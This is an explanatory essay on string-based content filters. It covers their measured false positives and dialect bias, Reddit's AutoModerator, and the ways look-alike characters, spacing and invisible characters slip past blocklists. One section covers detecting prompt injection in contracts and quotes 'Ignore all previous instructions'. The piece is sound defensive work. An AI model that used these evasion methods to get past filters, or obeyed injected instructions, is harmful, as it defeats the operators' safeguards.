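*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) tested a filter that removed comments containing any of ten words, chosen because they were the strongest signs of toxicity in a simple statistical model. The test used Civil Comments, a collection of 1.7 million online comments, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments, of which 58 per cent were toxic (its precision), and caught 33 per cent of all toxic comments (its recall). Its accuracy was nearly 95 per cent, but removing nothing would have scored 94.1 per cent, because only 5.9 per cent of the comments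 were toxic.

These figures imply that the filter wrongly removed about 24,000 of the 1.6 million harmless comments, or 1.5 per cent. At the same error rates, it would correctly flag 330 of the million messages above and wrongly flag about 15,000, a precision of about 2 per cent.

Reviewers can measure precision by reading only the flagged messages, but to measure recall they also have to find out how many harmful messages the filter let through. The study's solution is to label some of the unflagged comments and estimate what share of them is toxic. For the ten-word filter that share was 4.1 per cent, and an estimate off by up to a fifth would put recall between 28.9 and 37.9 per cent.

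Many of the texts that filters miss contain no word that a list could reasonably include. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) considered collecting Reddit posts about conflict over AI by searching for terms such as "clanker" and "luddite". It tested two keyword rules on 382 posts sampled by hand from polarised communities. The strict rule, which required either a conflict phrase or an AI term together with a contextual term, kept 113 posts (29.6 per cent), and a looser rule kept 156 (40.8 per cent). These shares aren't exactly recall, because some of the 382 posts may not have expressed any conflict. But the paper explains that people often expressed it through images, memes or the community they posted in, and the researchers decided to collect every post instead.

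### The C4 word list

The best-known audit of a word list concerns the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which Google researchers built from an April 2019 copy of the web to train language models. One cleaning step discarded every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where a false positive removes one suggestion rather than a whole page.

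Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared versions of the English corpus with and without this step:

| | Without the word list | With the word list | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Words and punctuation marks | 198 billion | 156 billion | 21% |

The list removed a much larger share of the text than of the pages because the pages it removed were longer. They averaged about 1,400 words and punctuation marks, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, and one occurrence was enough to remove the page.

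The researchers sorted 100,000 of the pages the list had removed into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law or politics. Some of the remaining 69 per cent may have been removed as intended, since the list also targeted hateful and obscene text, but the list still removed a good deal of material on serious subjects.

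The losses also fell unevenly. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the dialect of each page:

| Estimated dialect | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

The dialect model was trained on tweets and US census data, so its labels for web pages are rough, and they describe the text, not its author. But the gap between 42 and 6.2 per cent is too wide to dismiss as noise. Part of it likely arises because the list includes a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves without offence.

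Mentions of sexual orientations were more likely to coincide with removal than mentions of other identities, including racial and ethnic ones. The researchers then read 50 of the discarded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22 per cent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 per cent of the "gay" pages non-offensive or non-sexual, including several about same-sex marriage and dating. The sample is small, and most of its pages did contain the kind of material the list was supposed to remove.

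Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on such data to perform poorly on text by and about minorities, though they audited the corpus, not the models. They recommended against using blocklists to filter web data.

Some later corpora filtered pages by their web addresses instead of their text. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) uses a list of about 3.7 million web addresses and domains to filter adult content, drawn from a collection that schools use to control internet access. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for words in the address, weighted by severity. A health page that mentions sex can pass such a filter if its address isn't flagged. But one wrongly listed domain removes a whole site, and scoring the words in an address can still flag an innocent name, as in the Scunthorpe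 problem.

Developers still use word lists to filter training data, but now often for narrower subjects, and sometimes only to choose what a classifier should check, as O'Brien and colleagues did for dual-use biology.

### What Reddit's AutoModerator removes

Reddit has unusually detailed records of string filters in daily use. Volunteers moderate its communities with the help of AutoModerator, a program that applies rules they write. A rule can contain keywords, phrases or regexes, and can also check other things, such as an account's age. *ModSandbox* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that AutoModerator removed about 103.6 million items in 2021, or 58.9 per cent of everything moderators removed.

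For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) reports on their study. AutoModerator catches swear words reliably, but it also flags posts that quote them for a reason, such as a discussion of Donald Trump's remark about grabbing women. Users then have to ask a moderator to restore their posts. Robert Peck, who moderates two large picture-sharing communities, said in an interview for the article that he would be lost without AutoModerator. It can't analyse pictures, but he uses it to check their titles and to find punctuation that spam accounts favour.

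In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) measured how often moderators overturn such decisions, using 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 subreddits over the five years to November 2022. Bots took 44.1 per cent of these actions. About one action in seven was part of a dispute, in which different moderators had made conflicting decisions, and bots were involved in 46 per cent of these disputed actions. In 93 per cent of the disputes where a bot acted first and a human last, the bot removed the content and a human then directly reversed the removal.

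Some of the reversed removals were plain matching errors. A rule meant to enforce a ban on transgender topics contained the entry "tren", so it removed a comment with the word "entrenched". A racism filter removed a comment in which a European jokingly called himself a "europoor". Rules against spam led to fewer disputes, probably because spammers' links and formatting are more distinctive than the words people use in an argument.

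These figures can't be used to calculate a false positive rate for keywords, because the bots also acted on user reports and account age, and moderators sometimes remove a whole thread temporarily and then restore it. The paper also reports that 87 per cent of disputes began with a bot and ended with a human, which is hard to reconcile with the 46 per cent unless the two percentages count different things. The subreddits had volunteered to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial.

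A removal that nobody disputes may still be wrong. In political subreddits, AutoModerator removed comments such as "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot..." because they contained a listed insult, and human moderators rarely intervened. The moderators may have agreed with the rule or never seen the comments.

### Writing and maintaining the rules

Song and colleagues interviewed five moderators about using AutoModerator. None had a way to see in advance what a new rule would catch, and two tested their rules by posting from spare accounts. The moderators found most false positives only when users complained or when someone read through the log, which one moderator said he rarely did. Even after finding an error, they couldn't always tell which word had triggered it.

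The researchers then asked 20 moderators of online communities to write keyword rules for 595 posts from a subreddit about careers in computing. One task was to catch questions about getting a job in the field without a relevant degree, and the other was to catch posts related to Covid-19.

On the career-change task, the initial rules of ten moderators caught between 0 and 349 posts. Their agreement was 0.04, on a scale where 1 means all the rules flagged the same posts and 0 is the level expected by chance. On the Covid-19 task, eight of the ten caught either 40 or 41 posts, and agreement was 0.77. Nearly everyone who writes about Covid-19 uses one of a few words for it, but people can ask about changing careers in many ways. A filter entry for "silk lantern" resembles the Covid-19 rules, while a filter for "complaints about the project" would resemble the career-change rules.

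Two people who labelled the posts by hand, without writing rules, also agreed only moderately about which posts the career rule should catch, so the moderators' rules weren't the only source of disagreement.

The other ten moderators revised their rules in ModSandbox, a test environment that shows what a rule would catch among existing posts and suggests likely errors. Their agreement rose from 0.04 to 0.16 on the career task and from 0.61 to 0.73 on the Covid-19 task. Agreement fell slightly in the first group, who revised their rules without ModSandbox. A company could get some of the same benefit by running a new blocklist entry on last month's messages before turning it on.

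*A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review of research on bots, concludes that AutoModerator doesn't necessarily reduce moderators' workload, because they have to keep updating it as users' language changes and correspond with the many people it has wrongly banned. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) also notes that moderators often have to review what AutoModerator removes or flags.

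One way to reduce this work is to simplify the rules. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), a study of personal filters, left regexes out of its rule editor because they might be too difficult for ordinary users. Its program also added plurals and verb tenses automatically, so users didn't have to think of them.

A trained filter can help detect when a list has gone out of date. *Using Learning-based Filters to Detect Rule-based Filtering Obsolescence* runs one alongside the fixed rules and shows the administrator the most significant disagreements first. The trained filter makes mistakes too, but it can alert the administrator to a problem before users complain.

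### Regexes and classifiers on the same contracts

*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) is one of the few studies that test a string filter and trained classifiers on the same ordinary text, in this case legal contracts. Companies increasingly use language models to review contracts, so the other party might insert an instruction to influence the review. This is called prompt injection: text that a model reads as data contains instructions meant to control it.

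The researchers compared five regexes with eleven classifiers designed to detect prompt injection. They used 683 private contracts and 510 from a public collection called CUAD. To measure false positives, they ran each detector on the unaltered contracts. To measure recall, they inserted nine kinds of instruction into 60 contracts from each collection. The table gives results for the regexes and four of the classifiers. The false positive rates are for the classifiers' standard settings, while the recall figures are for settings adjusted to allow 1 per cent false positives:

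| Detector | False positives, private | False positives, CUAD | Recall, private | Recall, CUAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five regexes | 0.29% | 0.00% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2-86M | 1.02% | 0.20% | 21.3% | 23.9% |
| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 4.63% | 31.3% |
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 38.0% | 31.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% | 42.55% | 0.0% | 2.04% |

No classifier outperformed the regexes overall. Two classifiers not in the table flagged every contract in CUAD, and a third flagged nothing in either collection but also caught almost no attacks.

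Contracts are difficult for these classifiers because they are full of legitimate commands about what each party shall do. ProtectAI v2 reacted to the standard legal opening "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof" almost as strongly as to "Ignore all previous instructions". Long contracts are also more likely to be flagged, because most of the classifiers read a contract in pieces of 512 tokens and one flagged piece is enough to flag the document. If a classifier misfired independently on 1 per cent of pieces, it would flag about 18 per cent of harmless contracts with 20 pieces. The C4 list removed long pages for much the same reason.

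The regexes' results look better than they are because they were compared with weak methods. The regexes matched two of the nine kinds of instruction, a recall of 22.2 per cent, and wrongly flagged two of 683 contracts, a rate of 0.29 per cent. If one contract in a thousand contained an attack, these rates would give 222 correct flags and about 2,900 wrong ones in a million contracts, a precision of 7 per cent.

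General-purpose language models did much better. Claude Opus 4.8, told to consider whom each passage addressed and what effect it would have, flagged none of the clean contracts. A two-stage check, with Opus reviewing whatever the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 had flagged, reached 90 per cent recall on the private contracts and also produced no false positives.

Language models aren't always so accurate. A breach of one community's customs is harder to recognise than an instruction hidden in a contract. Alipour and colleagues gave six models comments from the Reddit logs, along with the subreddit's rules, and asked them to decide each case. Where moderators had disputed a bot's decision, the best model scored 0.59 on a measure that combines precision and recall for approvals and removals. Guessing would have scored about 0.5. The best model scored only slightly higher, 0.61, on cases that humans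 had handled without dispute.

Trained filters can also wrongly flag text because of individual words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several such filters on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injection. The Granite filter flagged 1.77 per cent of prompts with one such word and 10.62 per cent of those with three. LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none. The study didn't include a keyword filter, but one that listed those words would flag every prompt in the set.

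None of these studies isolates the effect of using a regex instead of a literal list. Heimann and colleagues tested regexes but no list of fixed phrases, and the Reddit logs mix the two. A fair test would run the same entries, written both ways, on the same messages. Without one, we have no measurement of how much recall regexes add on ordinary text or how many extra false positives they cause.

### What a false positive costs

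The 4,995 wrong flags in the example at the start of this section could be a serious problem or a minor one, depending on what the filter does after a match:

| Action | Effect on a harmless message | Effect on a harmful message |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The user gets a refusal | The model never receives it |
| Mask | The model receives it with a gap | The model receives the rest |
| Log | The user notices nothing | The model answers it |
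| Hold for review | The user waits for a person to approve it | A person can stop it |

Masking can be worse for the user than blocking. If the filter masks "silk lantern" in "How do I clean a silk lantern?", the model has to guess what the user wants to clean and may give advice that would damage the silk. With a refusal, the user at least knows that something went wrong.

Logging works well for a new entry with an unknown error rate, as long as someone reads the log and the harm doesn't need an immediate response. Having a person review flagged messages before the system answers is safer but slower. If each review takes 30 seconds, the 5,595 flags take about 47 hours, or nearly five minutes for each harmful message found. The reviewer never sees the 400 harmful messages that the filter missed.

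Some products let the operator choose the action separately from the rule. In VIRENA, a platform for experiments with simulated social media, a rule can be a list of keywords, a regex or an instruction to a language model, and any of these can flag a message, delete it or warn its author (*VIRENA*, 2026). Reddit is introducing a similar choice for a tool that uses AI to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a subreddit's rules. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) reports that moderators can have suspected violations removed automatically or flagged for review.

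VIRENA can also ban an author after a set number of violations, so small errors add up. If a filter wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless messages, someone who writes 1,000 of them can expect about five wrong flags. With a limit of three, that person would probably be banned without breaking any rule. In practice, people who often need a listed word, such as a shop assistant who sells silk lanterns, would get most of the wrong flags and could reach the limit in an afternoon.

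## Look-alike and substituted characters

If a filter blocks the project name "silk lantern", a person who wants to get the name through can replace a letter with a character that looks like it. With the Cyrillic letter і in place of the "i", the phrase looks the same on most screens, but the filter doesn't match it because the letter's code point is 1110 instead of 105. A colleague can still read the name, and a language model can often work it out from the rest of the sentence.

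It hardly matters if a filter misses a name with so many letters changed that neither a colleague nor the model can recognise it. The difficult cases are the many altered spellings that readers still understand.

### Kinds of substitution

These examples each change one letter of the project name:

| Substitution | Example | Code points | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from another script | sіlk lantern | Cyrillic і (1110) for i (105) | Switching between keyboards |
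| Styled letter | 𝗌ilk lantern | Mathematical s (120,268) for s (115) | Decorative text copied from a post |
| Accented letter | sílk lantern | í (237) for i (105) | A slip on a Spanish keyboard |
| Digit or symbol | si1k lantern | 1 (49) for l (108) | An error in a scanned document |

The Cyrillic і is a homoglyph of the Latin i, meaning the two look alike but have different code points. Type designers usually draw them identically, so a reader can't tell them apart.

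Unicode has bold, italic and other styled alphabets because mathematicians use a bold x and a plain x for different quantities. People also use these letters to decorate posts on sites that don't offer formatting, and the words are still easy to read.

Accents are visible, but English readers tend to ignore them. Readers recognize substituted digits and symbols partly by convention. A 1 looks like an l in many fonts, but 4 and @ look only vaguely like an "a", and readers understand them mainly because they have seen them used that way before.

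### What lists and character classes cost

Each of these spellings needs its own entry on a literal list. If each of the name's eleven letters had just two substitutes, there would be 3¹¹ = 177,147 spellings, but Amazon's and Microsoft's services each accept at most 10,000 entries.

A regex handles this much better because each character class covers one position. The pattern `l[a4@]nt[e3]rn` matches 3 × 2 = 6 spellings of "lantern", and eleven classes of three characters would match all 177,147 spellings of the full name. Each added substitute lengthens the pattern by only one character but multiplies the number of spellings it matches.

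But the author still has to know which characters to put in the classes. RubyDoc.info's *Unicode::Confusable*, the manual for a library that compares look-alike strings, lists 79 characters that Unicode's look-alike table treats as equivalent to the letter "o". They include Greek and Cyrillic letters, more than a dozen styled letters and the zeros of several Indian scripts. If each of the 11 letters in "silk lantern" had as many substitutes, the classes would contain 11 × 80 = 880 characters, which exceeds Bedrock's 500-character limit for a regex. Nobody could check such a pattern by reading it, because many of the characters look the same.

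Character classes that include digits also match ordinary text, especially if the keyword is short. The pattern `\b[s5][i1][l1]k\b` catches "s1lk" and "si1k", but it also matches "511k", as in "We spent 511k on marketing".

Symbols can make the word-boundary check fail too. In `\b[s$]ilk\b`, the character class accepts a dollar sign in place of the "s", but the pattern doesn't match "the $ilk budget" because the dollar sign isn't a word character.

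A character class matches only one character, so it also can't handle substitutions that swap one letter for two, or two for one. In many fonts "rn" looks like "m", so "silk lantem" can pass for the project name "silk lantern" at a glance. Matching both spellings requires an alternation, `lante(rn|m)`.

An operator may instead leave the pattern unchanged and replace digits with letters before matching. The digit 1 is a problem because it can stand for "i" or "l". Always changing it to "i" turns "si1k" into "siik", and always changing it to "l" turns "s1lk" into "sllk", so either rule misses a spelling of "silk". Replacing "1", "i" and "l" with the same symbol in both the message and the blocklist would catch both spellings, but it would also make "fail" and "fall" identical.

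### Compatibility normalisation

Unicode normalisation removes some of these differences without a handwritten list. An accented letter such as í can be a single code point or a plain "i" followed by a combining accent, which appears over it. Normalization Form C (NFC) uses the single code point where one exists, while Form D (NFD) splits the letter into its parts. After either conversion, the two versions of í match.

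Form KC (NFKC) goes further and replaces compatibility characters, which the Unicode standard defines as variants of ordinary ones. It changes "𝗌𝗂𝗅𝗄" to "silk" and converts the wide Latin letters that Japanese keyboards can produce to ordinary letters. It also turns a no-break space into an ordinary space, which fixes the copied project name that some regex engines miss.

NFKC doesn't change the Cyrillic і because it is a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin i. Ukrainian uses it in ordinary words, so converting it would leave Ukrainian text in a mixture of two alphabets. NFKC also doesn't remove accents or change an ordinary 1 to an "l". It doesn't convert most small capitals either, so "ꜱɪʟᴋ" remains different from "silk".

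NFKC can change the meaning of a text. It rewrites "10²" as "102", for example, so the model should still receive the original text.

To ignore accents, a filter can convert the text to NFD and delete the combining marks. This turns "sílk" into "silk", but it also turns the Spanish "año" (year) into "ano" (anus), so a filter with "ano" on its list would block New Year's greetings. Several Hindi vowel signs are combining marks, so deleting them would damage a large share of words. The method is safer if the filter applies it only to Latin letters and only for entries where the accent makes no difference.

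### The skeleton procedure

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) (Unicode Technical Standard #39) describes a way to compare strings by appearance. The method converts each string into a skeleton, in which look-alike characters have the same code point. The standard defines two strings as confusable if they have the same skeleton. Version 18.0 is dated 27 August 2026, and the Consortium's *Unicode Security Data (Confusables and Identifiers)* (2026) describes the data files for that version as final.

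The procedure has five steps:

1. Put the characters in the order in which they appear on the screen. This matters for text with Hebrew or Arabic letters, and a message without any right-to-left letters can skip it.
2. Convert the text to NFD.
3. Remove characters that are normally invisible.
4. Replace each remaining character with its prototype from the look-alike table, *confusables.txt*. A prototype is the character, or sequence of characters, that stands for a group of look-alikes. A character that isn't in the table stays the same.
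5. Convert the result to NFD again.

Suppose a message contains "sіlk 1antem", with a Cyrillic і, a 1 in place of the second "l" and an "m" in place of "rn". The first three steps change nothing. In the fourth, the table replaces these characters with "i", "l" and "rn", which produces "silk lantern". The table doesn't change the blocklist entry "silk lantern", so the two skeletons are the same and the filter finds a match.

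The filter has to convert the blocklist too. The skeleton of "modem" is "rnodern", because the conversion changes every "m" to "rn". If the filter converted only the messages, the entry "modem" would never match.

NFKC and skeletons catch different spellings:

| Text | Match after NFKC? | Match by skeleton? |
|---|---|---|
| 𝗌𝗂𝗅𝗄 lantern (styled letters) | Yes | Yes |
| sіlk lantern (Cyrillic і) | No | Yes |
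| si1k lantern | No | Yes |
| silk lantem | No | Yes |
| ſilk lantern (long s) | Yes | No |
| s1lk lantern | No | No |
| sílk lantern | No | No |

The last two fail because the table records appearance. It treats 1 as an "l", so "s1lk" becomes "sllk". It keeps accents because a reader can see them, though a combining dot can be almost invisible over an "i" that already has one. Python produces that sequence when it converts the Turkish "SİLK" to lowercase. The skeleton keeps the extra dot, so it doesn't match "silk". The Unicode Consortium suggests rejecting such combinations in a separate, optional check.

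The table replaces a capital I with a lowercase "l", so the skeleton of "SILK LANTERN" is "SlLK LANTERN", which doesn't match "silk lantern" even if the comparison ignores case. The operator can solve this by also storing the skeleton of the name in capitals. In lowercase that is "sllk lantern", so the second entry also catches "s1lk lantern". However, this makes the filter confuse some ordinary words. For example, "FAIL" has the skeleton "FAlL", which matches "fall" if the filter ignores case.

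The Unicode Consortium designed the procedure for identifiers, such as usernames and web addresses, not for whole messages. A filter has to search for a short skeleton within a long one. If it redacts matches, it also has to track the original positions, because each "m" takes up two places in the skeleton. The standard warns against using skeletons as normalised text or showing them to users. If a filter passed the skeleton of a message to a model, every "m" in the model's input would be misspelled.

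Skeletons can also change between Unicode versions. If a filter stores the skeletons of its blocklist and later updates its look-alike table, an entry could stop matching because a prototype has changed, so the operator has to recompute the stored skeletons after every update.

### Modem, modern and the long s

The word "modern" also has the skeleton "rnodern", because its "m" becomes "rn" and it already ends in "rn". An entry for "modem" would therefore flag every message that contains "modern". Whole-word matching wouldn't help, as both are whole words. If the company wants to catch every mention of a modem, and 20 messages mention one while 180 use the word "modern", the entry's precision falls from 100 to 10 per cent.

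An operator could avoid these false positives by not replacing "m" with "rn", but the filter would then miss "silk lantem". A better option is to keep the replacement but ignore a match if the original spelling is a different dictionary word. The filter would then allow "modern" and still catch "lantem".

The long s (ſ) causes a different problem because NFKC and the look-alike table convert it to different letters. *U+017F Latin Small Letter Long S*, a reference page for the character, describes it as a compatibility version of "s", and NFKC converts it to "s". The look-alike table maps it to "f", which it resembles. If a transcription of an old book contains "ſilk", the word becomes "silk" under NFKC and "filk" in a skeleton. An entry for "silk" would miss the word in the skeleton, while an entry for "filk", a kind of music popular with science fiction fans, would match it.

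The developer paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, found 31 such conflicts in data for Unicode 16.0. The table shows the results in lowercase:

| Characters | Number | NFKC | Look-alike table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long s | 1 | s | f |
| Variants of capital I | 16 | i | l |
| Styled digit 0 | 7 | 0 | o |
| Styled digit 1 | 7 | 1 | l |

Most of these conflicts don't affect a filter that applies NFKC and then the full skeleton procedure. NFKC changes a bold 1 to an ordinary 1, which the look-alike table then changes to "l", the same result as without NFKC. The zeros also end up the same either way, as do the capital I's unless the filter lowercases the text between the two steps. Only the long s ends up as a different letter than it would without NFKC.

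The conflicts matter more in programs that use only part of the procedure. For usernames, paultendo recommends applying NFKC and then rejecting any name that contains a look-alike character, without building a skeleton. His reduced table omits characters that NFKC already handles, leaving 613 of the original's roughly 6,565 entries. Rejecting names works because a site can ask the user for a different one, but a chat filter that rejected every message containing a Cyrillic letter from the table would block most Russian.

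Other programs skip normalisation. The Python package django-registration, which handles website sign-ups, looks up each character in the table directly, as paultendo notes in *confusable detection without nfkc*. A filter built that way would treat the long s as an "f".

### How complete the table is

The look-alike table misses some similar characters and includes others that don't look alike on every screen. A font scan by paultendo, described in *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, found 793 characters that could be added. Nearly half of them (377) resemble "l", "i" or "j", which are mostly a vertical stroke. The example "silk lantern" contains both "l" and "i", so the gap affects it more than most names.

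The scan measured how similar images of characters are, with 1 meaning identical. The closest match, a letter from ancient Roman inscriptions, scored 0.998 against "l". Another of the closest matches is a digit from a script for the Hmong language. Few employees would type either by accident, so adding them would probably cause few false positives in English messages. But a language model doesn't process images of the characters, so it might not recognise a rare Hmong digit as an "l" even if a person would.

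Whisper, a security company, drew characters in the fonts of three browser setups and found 2,402 look-alike pairs, but only 400 (17 per cent) looked alike in all three. It publishes a separate table for each setup, which may help when a browser's fonts are known. Developers of chat filters usually don't know which font the sender or reader has, so they have to choose between a broad table and one that misses pairs some people would confuse.

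Some of the table's breadth is deliberate. If A looks like B and B looks like C, the Unicode Consortium treats A and C as look-alikes too, even if a reader could tell them apart. This lets a program replace each character once and compare the results. The Consortium accepts that the test will sometimes produce false positives.

Software can also lag behind the standard. The Ruby library uses data from version 17.0, as does the Rust library described in Docs.rs' *disarm 0.10.0*, which has about 2,063 replacements from other characters to Latin ones. An operator who relies on such a library should check the version of its data as well as the version of the library.

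### Mixed-script detection

A filter can also look for words that mix letters from different scripts. A word that is Latin apart from one Cyrillic letter is suspicious, so this check can catch disguised words that aren't on any list.

The Unicode Consortium gives each character a set of scripts or writing systems it can belong to, and a string is mixed-script if no script or writing system is in every character's set. The word "sіlk" is written here with a Cyrillic і. Its Latin letters can belong to Latin text or to traditional Chinese text with Latin letters in it, but the і can belong only to Cyrillic, so the word is mixed-script.

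Digits, punctuation and mathematical letters can occur with any script, so the check accepts "si1k" and "𝗌𝗂𝗅𝗄". It also accepts a word written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, such as the standard's example, "scope". The filter still needs NFKC or a skeleton to catch these cases.

The larger difficulty is that people mix scripts for good reasons. A Russian employee might write a message in Cyrillic that includes "silk lantern" in Latin letters. A filter that checks the whole message for mixed scripts will flag it. Testing each word separately avoids that, but people also mix scripts without a space between them. Russian writers put a hyphen in "IT-компания" (IT company), and Japanese writers attach the particle の directly to a Latin name.

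The standard defines a series of restriction levels, each of which allows everything the previous one did. Leaving aside the final level, which has no restrictions at all, they treat single words as follows:

| Level | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII-only | Basic Latin letters, digits and symbols | silk |
| Single script | Words in any one script or writing system | шёлк |
| Highly restrictive | Latin with Japanese, Korean or certain Chinese text | lanternの |
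| Moderately restrictive | Latin with one other common script, but not Cyrillic or Greek | lantern with a Thai ending |
| Minimally restrictive | Any mixture of scripts | IT-компания, β-carotene and "sіlk" with a Cyrillic і |

The disguised project name, an everyday Russian word and the name of a chemical found in carrots are all on the same level, so an operator who blocks that level will block all three. Cyrillic and Greek get the strictest treatment because so many of their letters look like Latin ones, but this burdens scientists and people who write Russian, Ukrainian, Bulgarian or Greek.

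Splitting words at hyphens before the mixed-script check would stop it from flagging "IT-компания" and "β-carotene". The check would still flag "μm", the symbol for a micrometre, if the first character is the Greek letter mu. Unicode also has a separate micro sign that belongs to no particular script, but NFKC converts it to the Greek letter. A filter that normalises first will therefore find a mixture of scripts that wasn't in the original text.

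Suppose 200 of 10,000 messages contain an innocent mixed-script word and five contain a disguised one. The check flags all 205, so its precision is about 2 per cent. It works better as a trigger for a second check, in which the filter could compute a skeleton for each mixed-script word and block the message only if the result is on the list. This would let "IT-компания" through and block "sіlk lantern".

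The Unicode Consortium similarly warns that testing whether a string has any look-alike in another script flags many legitimate Cyrillic or Latin strings, because the two scripts have so many similar letters.

### Restoring the intended word

A skeleton replaces each character without using the rest of the word, so it can't distinguish a 1 that stands for "i" from one that stands for "l". A restoration method compares several possible readings and selects the most plausible.

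A filter can catch substituted characters by measuring the edit distance between each word in a message and each blocklist entry. This is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. If case is ignored, "S1lk" is one replacement away from "silk", but so is "milk". A filter that matches any word within one edit of "silk" would therefore also block ordinary questions that mention milk.

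The filter can avoid this by making replacements between similar characters add less to the distance. If replacing "i" with "1" adds 0.2 and replacing a letter with an unrelated one adds 1, then "s1lk" is 0.2 away from "silk" and "milk" is 1 away, so a limit of 0.5 separates them. The Unicode Consortium considered measuring similarity this way, but chose skeletons because they need much less computing and simpler data. A blocklist filter could limit the extra computing by measuring distances only for words that contain a digit, a symbol or an unexpected script.

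The limit should depend on the length of the entry. With the values above, "s1lk l4nt3rn" is 0.6 away from the project name if all three digits count as similar characters, so a limit of 0.5 would miss it. Raising the limit to 1 is fairly safe for a phrase of twelve characters, because few ordinary phrases are that close to it. For "silk" alone, a limit of 1 would also match "milk", "sulk" and "sill".

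Another method is to have a language model rewrite the message in standard spelling, then run the filter on the result. The model can use context and doesn't need a table of substitutes. But it takes far more computing than a string filter and can introduce errors, such as "correcting" a question about filk music to one about silk. If the filter checks both the original and the rewritten text, these errors can't hide a match in the original, but they can still create a false one.

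A method that restores most altered characters can still fail to restore many complete names. If it restores 95 per cent of altered characters and errors are independent, it will restore a name with two altered letters about 90 per cent of the time, but a name with eleven altered letters only about 57 per cent of the time (0.95¹¹). A useful test therefore counts how many complete names the filter recovers, and includes plenty of harmless text to measure how many false matches the method creates.

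The Unicode standard doesn't report such rates for skeletons. The font comparisons by paultendo and Whisper measure how similar characters look, not how often people use look-alikes to disguise words or how often a filter recovers the original word. An operator can get a first estimate by altering the project name in a copy of last month's messages, running the filter on both versions, and reading what it flags in the originals.

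## Spacing, invisible characters and encodings

A filter can miss the project name even when every letter is correct. Spaces, punctuation or invisible characters may separate the letters, or a program may have re-encoded the whole phrase as a different string. These changes often occur without any intent to hide the name. Web pages contain invisible line-break hints that people copy along with the text, and browsers write the space in a web address as "%20".

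### Separators between letters

Designers sometimes spread out the letters of a heading, and a program that extracts text from a PDF may turn the gaps into space characters, changing "SILK" to "S I L K". The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* notes that German and Russian also use wide letter spacing for emphasis.

A common remedy is a regex that allows other characters between the letters, such as `s\W*i\W*l+\W*k` with case ignored, where `\W` is any non-word character. The pattern catches "S I L K" and "s.i.l.k", but it also matches part of "Yes, I'll keep it". The match runs from the "s" of "Yes" to the "k" of "keep", because `\W*` accepts the comma, spaces and apostrophe in between and `l+` accepts both l's.

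Two small changes prevent that match, but each has a cost:

| Text | Means "silk"? | `s\W*i\W*l+\W*k` | Without the `+` | With `\b` at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s i l k | Yes | Match | Match | Match |
| sillk | Yes | Match | No match | Match |
| thes ilk budget | Yes | Match | Match | No match |
| s_i_l_k | Yes | No match | No match | No match |
| Yes, I'll keep it | No | Match | No match | No match |
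| people of this ilk | No | Match | Match | No match |

The word boundaries remove both false positives but miss "thes ilk", an easy typo to make. Replacing `\W` with `[\W_]` would let all three patterns catch the version with underscores.

Suppose 20 messages in a million contain a spaced-out "silk", while 500 contain something like "Yes, I'll know tomorrow". If the original pattern catches all 520, its precision on these messages is 20/520, or about 4 per cent.

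Longer entries are much less likely to match by accident. In random letters, a given four-letter sequence appears at about one position in 457,000, and the eleven letters of "silk lantern" at about one in 3.7 quadrillion. English isn't random, but a pattern that allows separators between the letters of "silk lantern" will rarely match anything except that phrase.

The filter can instead join runs of single letters before matching, which turns "s i l k" into "silk" and leaves "Yes, I'll keep it" unchanged. This misses "si lk", which has only one added space. It can also join a neighboring one-letter word, turning "a s i l k lantern" into "asilk lantern", so the entry has to match as a substring.

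Overlapping alternatives, as in `s(\s|\W)*i`, carry the same risk of excessive backtracking as nested repetitions, because a space can match either `\s` or `\W`.

### Characters that display nothing

Unicode contains characters that affect the layout of text without having a shape of their own. If one of them stands between the "l" and the "k" of "silk", the word normally looks the same on screen, but a literal filter doesn't match it. These are the ones a filter is most likely to meet:

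| Character | Code point | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Soft hyphen | 173 | Marks where a word may break at the end of a line |
| Zero-width space | 8203 | Marks word breaks in scripts without spaces, such as Thai and Khmer |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 8204 | Keeps apart two letters that would otherwise connect |
| Zero-width joiner | 8205 | Connects letters, or combines several emoji into one |
| Word joiner | 8288 | Prevents a line break |
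| Variation selectors | 65024–65039 and others | Choose between versions of a character, such as plain or coloured |
| Tag characters | 917,504–917,631 | Spell region codes in a few flag emoji |

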